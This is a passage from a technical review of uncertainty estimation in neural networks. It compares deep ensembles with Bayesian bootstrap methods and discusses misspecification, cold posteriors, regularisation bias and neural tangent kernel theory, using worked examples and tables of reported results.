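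A forecast that included new inputs would change this. Suppose the simulated future contained the input (0, 0, 1) with an answer y drawn once per simulation from N(0, 1). Every fit would then set the third weight to y, and the variance at (0, 0, 1) would be 1 even from a zero start. Wu and Williamson are right that a forecast that only repeats the observed points leaves this variation out. But the variance is 1 because of the distribution we chose for y, so their remedy needs an assumption about answers at unseen inputs, just as a prior does. They acknowledge that no forecast is uniquely correct unless one knows how the data arise.

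If the answers are noisy, the forecast is also wrong at the training inputs. A second measurement at (1, 0, 0) might give 0.7, but the Bayesian bootstrap allows only the answer 1.

The false forecast is not always harmless when a model underfits. Suppose we observe (1, 0, 0) twice, with answers 0.5 and 1.5, and (0, 1, 0) once. No linear model can fit all three answers, so the data weights matter again, and the fitted w₁ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. But if training starts from zero, w₃ is still zero in every fit, so the predictions at (0, 0, 1) have zero spread.

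An exact fit can also be harmless. If we add a noise-free observation at (0, 0, 1) to the original two, the data determine all three weights. The spread is then zero everywhere, which is correct if the relationship is linear. The forecast of repeats is a problem when the data leave part of the function undetermined and predictions at future inputs depend on that part. This is usually the case for large networks that fit every point, but we can't establish it from the training error alone.

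### The comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Wu and Williamson tested the equivalence on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each ensemble had four convolutional networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They trained each network until it labelled every training image correctly, and then for another 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

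They first compared the two methods starting from the same four random sets of weights. In a separate comparison, they started both from the networks of a fully trained deep ensemble and trained for another 1,000 epochs. To compute the calibration error in the table, they sorted test predictions into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Dataset and start | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, Bayesian bootstrap | Calibration error, deep ensemble | Calibration error, Bayesian bootstrap |
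|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 99.33% | 99.17% | 0.41% | 0.24% |
| MNIST, trained | 99.33% | 99.33% | 0.40% | 0.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 91.52% | 91.21% | 2.32% | 2.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trained | 91.57% | 91.55% | 2.42% | 2.37% |

From random starts, the Bayesian bootstrap mislabelled more of the 10,000 test images than the deep ensemble did, by 16 on MNIST and 31 on Fashion-MNIST, but its calibration was slightly better on both. Its cross-entropy on the Fashion-MNIST test images was 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the deep ensemble. From trained starts, both methods scored 0.59. Wu and Williamson suggest that the data weights may have steered the networks towards different solutions early in training, or that uneven weights slowed convergence.

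Starting from trained networks is a weak test of the theorem. A network that already fits every training image with high confidence has a tiny loss and therefore tiny gradients, so it will barely move under any moderate data weights. The near-identical scores show that reweighting the data barely changes a finished ensemble, but not that two networks trained from scratch with different data weights would end up in the same place.

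The random starts are more informative, but the two ensembles shared their starting weights, which would make them similar even if the data weights had some effect. A more direct test would train many networks from the same start, with the examples in the same order, and vary only the data weights, so that any spread in the predictions would come from those weights. Four networks per ensemble are also too few to compare how often each method reaches a particular solution.

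More importantly, the experiment measured accuracy, calibration and loss on ordinary test images, but not the spread of the predictions. Two ensembles can have the same average accuracy even if the members of one disagree much more than the members of the other. The results therefore support the claim that data weights make little practical difference to predictions after very long training, but the experiment did not test whether either method understates epistemic uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs.

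### Resampling in neural networks

The invariance result does not cover the ordinary bootstrap, because a resample gives some observations zero weight. A large resample contains only about 63.2% of the distinct observations, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave this as a reason resampling can harm networks.

Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether missing points explain the poor results. They adjusted for the number of unique points and found that ensembles trained on resamples still had no advantage over simpler methods, so the missing points were not the whole explanation. Wu and Williamson cite the study as attributing the poor results to the missing points, but the actual finding suits their theory better. If lost data were the only problem, correcting for it should have revealed some benefit from varying the data.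 One would expect no benefit if networks that fit every point barely respond to such variation.

The study used only small ensembles on problems with little noise, and it scored each prediction separately. Resampling might still help when labels are noisy, or when a decision depends on how errors at several inputs are related.

Even if resampling does not improve predictions, variation from the data is still a source of error, and a deep ensemble's spread leaves it out. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) estimates this variation by briefly retraining each ensemble member on new data. However, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that variation from training is often larger.

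### Bootstraps near the point of exact fit

Linear regression shows what happens to bootstrap methods as a model approaches an exact fit. El Karoui and Purdom (2015), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied models in which p/n, the number of weights per observation, was below one. They asked only whether a bootstrap could give a reliable interval for a single weight chosen in advance.

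The pairs bootstrap is the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples inputs together with their answers. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and creates new answers by adding randomly chosen training errors, or residuals, to the model's predictions. El Karoui and Purdom found that the residual bootstrap underestimates the variance and the pairs bootstrap overestimates it.

The residual bootstrap fails because a flexible model fits part of the noise. In least squares with p weights and n observations, the residuals have only about 1 − p/n times the variance of the true noise. In simulations with 500 observations, the nominal 95% intervals missed the true weight 10–15% of the time at p/n = 0.3 and about 20% of the time at 0.5. Statisticians can correct for this in least squares by dividing each residual by √(1 − h), where h measures how strongly the prediction at an observation depends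 on its own observed value. But if the model fits every point, every residual is zero and every h is one, so the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

The pairs bootstrap fails because a resample has fewer distinct observations than the original data, which makes the fit less stable. When p/n, the ratio of weights to observations, was 0.5, its intervals were 80% wider than necessary even with well-behaved inputs. When p/n is above about 0.63, a large resample usually has fewer distinct observations than the model has weights, so the resample no longer determines a unique fit.

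El Karoui and Purdom also derived a formula for the expected bootstrap variance under random data weights when the inputs are normally distributed. We can apply it to the Bayesian bootstrap with independent exponential weights, ignoring values extremely close to zero, which the theorem excludes. The table gives each method's variance as a multiple of the true variance.

| Weights per observation, p/n | Residual bootstrap | Pairs bootstrap | Bayesian bootstrap |
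|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | no unique fit | 0.33 |

The share of the true variance that the Bayesian bootstrap recovers falls towards zero as p approaches n. This supports Wu and Williamson's claim about reweighting in regression, a setting that their theorem does not cover. The problem develops gradually, and at p/n = 0.3, where the model is far from fitting every point, the method already misses about a third of the variance.

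Choosing other data weights can correct the variance, but the result is sensitive to the choice. El Karoui and Purdom mixed constant weights with resampling counts and found that, at p/n = 0.5, the variance was correct when the share of resampling was 0.92. A share of 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large. The correct share also depends on the distribution of the inputs, which users rarely know.

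Logistic regression has a similar problem. In *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Zhao and Candès (2022) simulated a model with 400 weights and 4,000 observations and followed one weight whose true value was 4.78. Across repeated datasets, its estimate averaged 5.56 with a standard deviation of 1.34. The pairs bootstrap, run on one dataset, gave an average of 8.63 and a standard deviation of 1.71. Each resample contained only about 2,530 distinct observations, which raised the effective ratio of weights to observations from 0.10 to 0.16. With a higher ratio or a stronger relationship between inputs and labels, a resample can be separable even when the original data are not, and then no finite weights minimize the logistic loss.

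The pairs bootstrap errs in the opposite direction once the model has more weights than observations. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, analysed this case with a penalty on the squared weights. They found that both the pairs and the residual bootstrap underestimated the variance when the penalty was very small. Below the point of exact fit, their calculations agree with El Karoui and Purdom's results, although their review of earlier work accidentally swaps the two methods.

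The residual bootstrap fails here because the residuals are practically zero. The two-point example suggests one reason the pairs bootstrap fails. A new dataset might contain an input with a nonzero third coordinate, which would change the third weight, but resampling the two existing observations can't change it.

Clarté and colleagues found that the penalty that gives the best predictions greatly reduces the underestimate, especially for the residual bootstrap, but does not remove it. With few observations per weight, resampling also gave less variance than the exact Bayesian posterior. In the two-point example, a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) changes the Bayesian bootstrap's fitted w₁ from 1 to v₁/(v₁ + λ), so w₁ varies with the data weights again. The third weight is zero in every fit, so the spread at (0, 0, 1) is still zero.

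## Five meanings of misspecification

Wu and Williamson call deep ensembles misspecified because of the future data that the ensembles implicitly forecast. Other researchers use the word for a model that can't represent the truth, a wrong assumption about noise, an unsuitable prior, or a training method that doesn't produce the distribution claimed for it. A method can have one of these faults without another, so calling it misspecified tells readers little unless the critic says which assumption is false.

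| False assumption | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Function class | No setting of the parameters gives the true function | Check whether errors on held-out data persist as the training set grows |
| Noise model | Outcomes vary around the function differently from what the model assumes | Compare repeated outcomes at the same input with the assumed distribution |
| Prior | The prior gives too little probability to functions like the true one | Compare functions drawn from the prior with further observations |
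| Forecast | Simulated future observations differ from real ones | Compare the forecast with held-out observations |
| Training | The trained networks do not follow the distribution claimed for them | Compare them with an exact calculation or very long sampling |

*A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2023) argues that research on uncertainty neglects misspecification, although every model is misspecified to some degree. Some researchers assume that their model is flexible enough to avoid the problem. More often, according to the paper, researchers ignore it. Others count misspecification as part of epistemic uncertainty, so two papers can use that term for different quantities. The paper relies on thought experiments and a selection of the literature, so it does not establish how common the neglect is.

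### The function class

According to Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a model is correctly specified if some parameter value gives exactly the distribution that produced the data. If no such value exists, the posterior usually settles on the closest one as data accumulate. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density g to the model's density p_θ:

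KL(g‖p_θ) = E[log g(y) − log p_θ(y)],

where the average is over outcomes y drawn from g. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Only the second term depends on θ, so the closest parameter is the one that gives real outcomes the highest average log-probability. If the model assumes normal noise with a fixed variance, this is the parameter with the smallest average squared error.

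Suppose the true average outcome is x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model predicts wx. The average squared error is smallest at w = (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. At x = 1 the true average is 1, but the posterior concentrates around a prediction of 0.75. The table assumes a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior, and it ignores chance differences between datasets.

| Observations | Posterior mean at x = 1 | Posterior standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
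|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 7.9 |
| 30,000 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 25 |

More data make this model more confident but do not make it correct. Its intervals for the closest parameter can also have the wrong width, because the posterior variance follows 1/(nJ), while the variance of the fit between datasets follows I/(nJ²).

Adding a weight for x² would solve the problem here, and large networks use the same remedy on a much larger scale. Fisher and Marzouk write that although a restrictive class of functions can be "confidently wrong", a richer one may contain several that fit the data perfectly, which gives the prior more influence.

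The remedy is incomplete because an exact fit shows only that the class contains a function that matches the training answers. The linear model in the two-point example fits both observations but cannot represent a curve. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, according to a well-known theorem. But Kato and colleagues point out that it may need an exponential number of neurons, and that training may not find the right function even if the network can represent it.

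### The noise model

Kato and colleagues define a model as misspecified when the true distribution lies outside the set of distributions the model can represent. That set depends on both the function class and the noise model, and their main examples concern noise. In one, the model assumes normal noise, but the actual noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The model could not learn the right distribution even with infinite data.

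Their other example is a self-driving car at a fork in the road. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered left, coded as −1, and half steered right, coded as +1. The closest normal distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, so the car's most probable action is to drive straight between the two lanes. Networks trained on many such records could all correctly learn the average of 0. They would then agree with one another, so the spread of their predictions would not reveal the problem. Adding weights makes the predicted average more flexible but does not change the assumed bell shape.

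A classifier does not have this problem with the shape of the noise distribution, because it gives each label its own probability. Its noise model can still be wrong if the dataset contains only examples with unusually clear labels.

### Cold posteriors

The debate about noise in classification grew out of a puzzling result. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. Both predicted worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. Predictions improved when they raised the posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and loss were clearly better at temperatures below 1/10 and stayed better down to 1/10,000. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect.

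Cooling to T = 0.1 counts each observation ten times. If the likelihood, the prior and the sampling were all correct, this overcounting should make predictions worse on average. The effect therefore suggests that at least one of the three is wrong.

Some methods cool the whole posterior, while others apply the temperature only to the likelihood, which researchers usually call tempering. The difference matters for epistemic uncertainty, as the following results show for the two-point example with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a noise variance of 0.25, a standard normal prior and T = 0.1.

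| Distribution | Mean of w₁ | Variance of w₁ | Variance at (0, 0, 1), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tempered likelihood | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Cold posterior | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

The cold posterior loses 90% of the variance at (0, 0, 1), where there are no data. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling also improved calibration, but they measured this on test images of the same kind as the training images. Such results do not show that a cold posterior gives suitable uncertainty far from the data.

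*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to a misspecified likelihood. CIFAR-10's creators left out ambiguous images. Suppose an image enters a dataset only if S people independently give it the same label. If one person chooses that label with probability p under the model, all S choose it with probability pˢ, which is the ordinary likelihood tempered with T = 1/S.

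For example, if two people each choose between two labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they agree on the first label with probability 0.81 and on the second with probability 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Wenzel and colleagues had objected that a tempered likelihood is not a valid distribution over labels because its probabilities don't sum to 1. In Aitchison's model, the missing 0.18 is the probability that the two people disagree and the image is left out. The model matches tempering only approximately, because standard training ignores the rejected images.

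Aitchison tested the theory in three ways:

- He trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that each had about 50 human labels. Cooling helped greatly when he used one label per image but made little difference when he used all 50.
- From a large collection of galaxy photographs, he made one dataset of images with the strongest agreement among labellers and another of randomly chosen images. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the clear images and by only about 20% on the random ones.
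- He added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. As he added more, the benefit of cooling disappeared and then reversed.

The experiment with 50 labels is weaker evidence than it seems, because using all 50 multiplies the evidence in much the same way as tempering. Aitchison acknowledges this but argues that Bayesian inference should use every available label. The galaxy experiment tests his theory more directly. Some effect remained for the random images, which he says may have other causes, such as inaccurate sampling.

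Curation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) describes an earlier study, led by Izmailov, that repeated the experiments of Wenzel and colleagues without data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of images. The effect vanished, although the images were as carefully curated as before. Kapoor and colleagues explained in 2022 that the usual way of implementing augmentation gives the data too little weight, and that cooling corrects this. But the effect remained when Nabarro and colleagues used a more principled form of augmentation.

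*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that any one of the three factors in its title can produce the cold posterior effect on its own. Whichever factor is responsible, cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows.

It can also be impossible to tell whether the likelihood or the prior is misspecified. Marek and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, ordinary posteriors with Gaussian priors had low confidence on the training images, whatever the scale of the prior. When they kept the likelihood but switched to a prior that favours confident predictions on those images, they nearly matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The 2024 work on underfitting likewise shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior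 under a different likelihood and prior.

The effect still has no agreed explanation. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that it was not completely explained, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats it as a reason to question both inference methods and priors. *Priors Matter* (2025) examines the question in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Good uncertainty estimates matter more there because the system starts with few observations and uses the estimates to decide what to try.

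Statisticians who distrust a model make its posterior warmer more often than colder. Jewson describes methods that raise the likelihood to a power w, usually below 1, to guard against overconfidence. Whether the posterior should be warmer or colder depends on how the model is wrong. If a model assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true variance is 0.25, w should be 4, which amounts to tempering with T = 0.25. If it assumes 0.25 but the true variance is 1, w should be 1/4.

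### The prior over functions

The prior can be wrong even if the function class and the noise model are both right. Suppose the true weights in the two-point example are (1, 2, 5) and the answers contain no noise. The linear class contains the true function, and every method in the table fits both observations exactly. But the methods give very different predictions at (0, 0, 1), where the true answer is 5.

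| Method | Prediction at (0, 0, 1) | Distance to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bootstrap, zero start | 0 in every fit | Excluded |
| Cold posterior, N(0, 1) prior, T = 0.1 | N(0, 0.1) | 16 standard deviations |
| Posterior, N(0, 1) prior | N(0, 1) | 5 standard deviations |
| Posterior, prior variance estimated from the answers | N(0, 2.5) | 3.2 standard deviations |
| Posterior, N(0, 25) prior | N(0, 25) | 1 standard deviation |

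Under the standard normal prior, a third weight at least this far from zero has a probability of about one in 1.7 million. We cannot detect the problem from the two observations, because answers of 1 and 2 are unremarkable under that prior. The N(0, 25) prior does well here, but we chose it knowing the answer.

One noise-free observation at (0, 0, 1) would correct the posterior completely, because a normal prior gives every value of the third weight some probability density. Jewson considers a wrong prior less troublesome than a wrong model when the number of parameters is fixed, because the prior's influence fades as data accumulate. In overparameterised networks, a wrong prior can be more troublesome than a wrong model. Their function class is rarely the main problem, but Fisher and Marzouk found that the prior's influence may not fade if the network grows with the dataset.

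### The forecast of future data

Wu and Williamson object to the forecast that future observations will only repeat past ones. With continuous data, this forecast always fails the test in the opening table.

One can object that this charge also counts against Bayesian bootstraps that give accurate intervals in classical problems, because every Bayesian bootstrap makes the same false forecast. Statisticians even use the method to correct other kinds of misspecification. Jewson lists matching the Bayesian bootstrap as one way to choose the power w when the noise model is wrong.

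Wu and Williamson already allow for this, since they treat the false forecast as harmful only once the data weights no longer change the fit. This answers the objection well because they judge the forecast by its consequences.

Choosing w to match the Bayesian bootstrap works for the constant model fitted to fifty 1s and fifty 2s. With an assumed noise variance of 1, it gives a sensible w of about 4. The repair fails in the two-point example, where the Bayesian bootstrap gives w₁ zero variance when training starts from zero. If the model assumes any noise, only an infinite w can match that.

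A better criterion is whether a real future observation could change the prediction of interest in a way that no repeat of an old one could. With true weights (1, 2, 5), for example, an observation at (0, 0, 1) would change the prediction there from 0 to 5. Checking whether the fit responds to data weights is less reliable because, as in the earlier examples, a fit can respond to them and still miss the uncertainty at (0, 0, 1), or stay fixed when there is no uncertainty left to miss. The commuter's longest possible ride also meets the better criterion, although it involves no neural network, so the problem is much more common in overparameterised models but not unique to them.

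A forecast that includes new inputs can still be wrong about their answers. The earlier forecast drew the answer at (0, 0, 1) from N(0, 1). It has the same fault as the standard normal prior, because the true answer of 5 is again five standard deviations from the mean.

### The training method

A model with a suitable function class, noise model and prior can still give wrong uncertainty because training does not produce the posterior. Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, treats the weights, or small groups of them, as independent and searches for the distribution of that form closest to the posterior.

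Suppose a model has two weights with standard normal priors, and we observe their sum once, at the input (1, 1), with a noise variance of 0.1. The exact posterior gives the weights a strong negative correlation, because a larger value of one requires a smaller value of the other. The mean-field approximation cannot represent this correlation and gives each weight an independent variance of 1/11.

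| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field, T = 0.52 | Mean-field, T = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), observed | 0.095 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 2 |
| (1, −1), unseen | 2 | 0.18 | 0.095 | 2 |

The approximation overstates the variance at the observed input and greatly understates it at the unseen one. Cooling can correct the variance at the observed input, but it makes the understatement at the unseen one worse. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that a suitable temperature below 1 can recover the exact posterior's predictions, and suggests that inputs unlike the training data may need a temperature above 1. Cooling can therefore help because the inference is faulty, even if the likelihood and the prior are right.

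In wide networks, the mean-field approximation can also fail to match the exact posterior's predictions. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) analyses linear networks with one hidden layer of M neurons. As M grows, the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior regardless of the data. Tempering the likelihood with a temperature proportional to 1/√M can recover the exact posterior's mean, and a temperature proportional to 1/M can recover its variance. The paper proves that no temperature of the form τ/Mᶜ, with τ and c constant, recovers both.

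Faulty inference is less likely to explain the original cold posterior results. Wenzel and colleagues used sampling instead of a mean-field approximation, and their diagnostics suggested that the sampling was accurate. Their sampler also predicted best at T = 1 on artificial data drawn from the model. Deep ensembles need a separate check because wide ones can have a spread that matches no Bayesian posterior.

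### Bias from regularisation

Regularisation is anything that restrains training to prevent overfitting, such as stopping early or penalising large weights. Jiménez and colleagues argue that it distorts uncertainty estimates even when the model can represent the truth. Regularisation can pull all the networks in an ensemble towards the same wrong prediction, so the spread of their predictions does not reflect the error. If the networks also estimate the noise, their noise estimates can wrongly include this shared error.

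A penalty has this effect in the two-point example. Let the true weights again be (1, 2, 5), with no noise, and add ½β(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) to half the summed squared error, with β = 0.25. Every network then ends at (0.8, 1.6, 0), whatever its initial weights. The spread is zero at every input, although the prediction at (0, 0, 1) is wrong by 5. The training errors are 0.2 and 0.4, so estimating the noise variance from them would give 0.1 instead of zero.

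Jiménez and colleagues derive the same pattern for networks that predict both an average f̂(x) and a noise variance. If f(x) is the true average and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the expected estimate of the noise is

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + σ²(x).

They tested the argument on artificial data with one input. The true function oscillated rapidly on the left of the input range, where the data had little noise, and was smooth on the right, where the data were noisy. To measure how much predictions really vary, they drew 20 datasets of each size and trained ten networks on each from different random starts. They compared this variation with the spread of a ten-member deep ensemble trained on one dataset. The table shows their average variances converted to standard deviations.

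| Training observations | Average bias of the ensemble | Ensemble's spread | Variation across datasets and starts | Overestimate of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The ensemble's bias was larger than its spread at both sizes. In the difficult region on the left, the ensemble overestimated the noise and underestimated the epistemic uncertainty.

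They also claim that all eight methods they tested give lower epistemic uncertainty than the reference, but some of their own averages are higher. With 100 observations, the reference variance was 0.041, while variational inference gave 0.079, a sampling method 2.1 and the Laplace approximation 4.2. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the function, which is a different fault from overconfidence.

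A test on real data used about 1.2 million New York taxi trips, split into 100 separate subsets of 12,067. Five networks were trained on each subset to predict trip duration. The average variance across all 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the random starts. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave an average variance of 0.0083. It missed about a third of the total, mostly the variance that comes from training on different samples of trips. The ensemble's estimate was too low for about 80% of test trips according to the paper's text, but about 70% judging by a figure caption.

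The taxi results give less support to the claim about noise. On average, the deep ensemble's noise variance of 0.1222 was only 0.0004 from the reference value, though the gap was larger where the predictions were worse. The reference value also came from neural networks, trained on all the trips, so the comparison would not reveal any bias they shared with the ensemble.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of regularisation either, because the researchers did not vary its strength. Limited data or incomplete training could have caused the same bias. The results do show that a flexible function class does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. But estimating noise from training errors would produce the opposite bias in networks that fit every training point exactly, because those errors are zero even when the training answers are noisy.

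## What disagreement between separately trained networks measures

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds. Their disagreement therefore leaves out any error they all share and the variation that a different training sample would cause. Practitioners still widely use this disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. Defenders argue that the seeds account for most of the uncertainty. Critics argue that the disagreement mainly indicates how far the predictions would move if the network were wider. The two sides are partly describing different models, because some analyses start every member from the same function and others start each member from a random one.

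### A defence based on the bootstrap

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the label and the parameters. They first work out its size when data are plentiful. Suppose there are two labels, the true probability of "plus" is p, and the posterior variance of the predicted probability is V. The mutual information is then approximately

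V/(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p)) bits.

If the posterior standard deviation is 0.1, this gives a mutual information of 0.029 bits at p = 0.5 and 0.080 bits at p = 0.9, so the same spread produces more mutual information when the outcome is nearly certain. The mutual information shrinks in proportion to 1/n because V does.

The Bayesian bootstrap can provably estimate the mutual information by treating the refitted models as posterior samples. As the amount of data grows, the ratio of the true mutual information to this estimate approaches one, because the posterior and the distribution of the refitted parameters approach normal distributions with the same variance.

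A network's fit depends on its seed as well as on the data weights, so Jain and Bates split the estimate in two. For each set of data weights, they train several networks with different seeds. The seed part is the mutual information among networks that share their data weights, averaged over the sets. The resampling part is the mutual information that remains between the sets after averaging each set's predictions over its seeds. For example, four networks might give "plus" these probabilities:

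| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data weights A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Data weights B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The overall average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The averages for A and B each have an entropy of 0.971 bits, so the resampling part is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. The four separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.675 bits, so the seed part is 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits. The resampling part is about a tenth of the seed part.

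A deep ensemble corresponds to a single row of this table, with equal data weights. If the seed part is much larger than the resampling part, and the ensemble's mutual information is close to the seed part, the ensemble captures most of the bootstrap estimate.

Jain and Bates tested both conditions on four classification tasks. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For ISIC, a set of 900 skin lesion photographs, they trained a small network on features from a larger pretrained one. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles on four topics, they fine-tuned a small language model. For each task, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets and 25 more on the original data, except on ImageNet, where they used ten instead of 25.

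Each slope in the table relates two quantities across all test examples. A slope of 0.11 means the first quantity is typically 11% of the second.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, resampling part to seed part | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Slope, deep ensemble to seed part | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed part | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

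The part of the estimate due to the random seed was larger on every task, and deep ensembles tracked it closely. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they approximate the larger part of an estimate that is correct in the limit of unlimited data.

### The gap between the theorem and the experiments

The theorem assumes that the model is correctly specified and that its parameters are identifiable, meaning that different parameters imply different distributions of labels. It describes the posterior using the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, whose conditions include identifiability and an invertible information matrix (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024, *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*). Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability can seem doubtful for deep networks.

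These assumptions also imply that the seed part should be close to zero. With enough data, an identifiable model has a single best fit for each set of data weights. If training finds that fit, every seed leads to the same predictions, and all the variation comes from the data weights. A large seed part therefore means that training stopped before reaching the best fit or that many fits are equally good. The theorem covers neither case, so it validates only the part of the bootstrap estimate that comes from the data weights. In the experiments, that part is smaller than the seed part, which is the part deep ensembles capture.

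The resampling part may also be small because reweighting the data is a poor substitute for collecting new data. Wu and Williamson's argument implies that changing the data weights will barely affect networks that fit every point. In the regression version of the two-point example, the weights have no effect at any input, even if the answers are so noisy that a second sample would give quite different ones. New data could therefore make a substantial difference even when the resampling part is small.

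In an additional experiment, Jain and Bates replaced the continuous data weights with ordinary resampling, which leaves some examples out. The slope relating the resampling part to the seed part rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on ISIC. In large samples, both kinds of weights have nearly the same variance around their average, and the theorem implies both should give the same answer. The doubling on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that missing examples affect a network in a way that uneven weights do not, as the invariance argument predicts.

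However, invariance cannot be the whole explanation. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes, and the paper reports their test accuracy but not their training error, so they may not have fitted every point. Reweighting also lowered the average network's test accuracy from 83% to 80%, which would not happen if the data weights had no influence.

The taxi experiment by Jiménez and colleagues used separate samples of trips instead of reweighted ones. The data contributed about a third as much variance as the random starts, which is close to the slopes for ImageNet and AG News. This is only one regression task, but it shows that seeds can matter more than the choice of sample even with separate samples. The data mattered more when Jain and Bates kept only 5% of CIFAR-10, but the seed part still dominated. The slope rose from 0.11 to 0.21, and the rank correlation between the deep ensemble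 and the seed part fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

Averaging over more seeds stabilises a prediction but adds no information about the input. So even when seeds account for much of the uncertainty, this does not support Jain and Bates's suggestion that practitioners who want less uncertainty may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. The two-point example is a better defence of deep ensembles than the bootstrap theorem. At least when training reaches an exact fit, seeds can change a prediction only where the data leave it undetermined, so disagreement between seeds can be a sign of missing data.

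### Random starts in very wide networks

The theory of very wide networks shows how the random seed affects a prediction. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) builds on results by Jacot, Lee and their colleagues about networks trained on squared error with very small steps. Let f₀ be the function the untrained network computes. In a very wide network, each weight moves only slightly, so the linear approximation around the starting weights becomes accurate. The neural tangent kernel Θ, the product of the sensitivities J(x) and J(x′), becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

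The trained function then follows in four steps:

1. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training examples' sensitivities to the weights, so the total change is a₁J(x₁) + … + aₙJ(xₙ) for some numbers a₁, …, aₙ.
2. This changes the output at any input x by a₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + aₙΘ(x, xₙ), or Θ(x, X)a for short.
3. An exact fit requires the changes at the training inputs to cancel the initial errors, so Θ(X, X)a = y − f₀(X).
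4. Solving for a and adding the change to the starting function gives f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

If we write q(x) for Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹, we can rearrange the result as

f(x) = q(x)y + [f₀(x) − q(x)f₀(X)].

The term q(x)y is the same for every member. The bracket is what remains of a member's starting function at x after training has corrected it at the training inputs and carried those corrections over to x. This remainder is zero at every training input, but it usually differs between members at an unseen input, which is why they disagree there. The answers y do not appear in the remainder, so they do not affect the disagreement.

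The remainder is also the error of a network whose output starts at zero and which is trained to match f₀ at the training inputs. Random network distillation uses this kind of error to detect unfamiliar inputs. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) connects this method to deep ensembles for infinitely wide networks.

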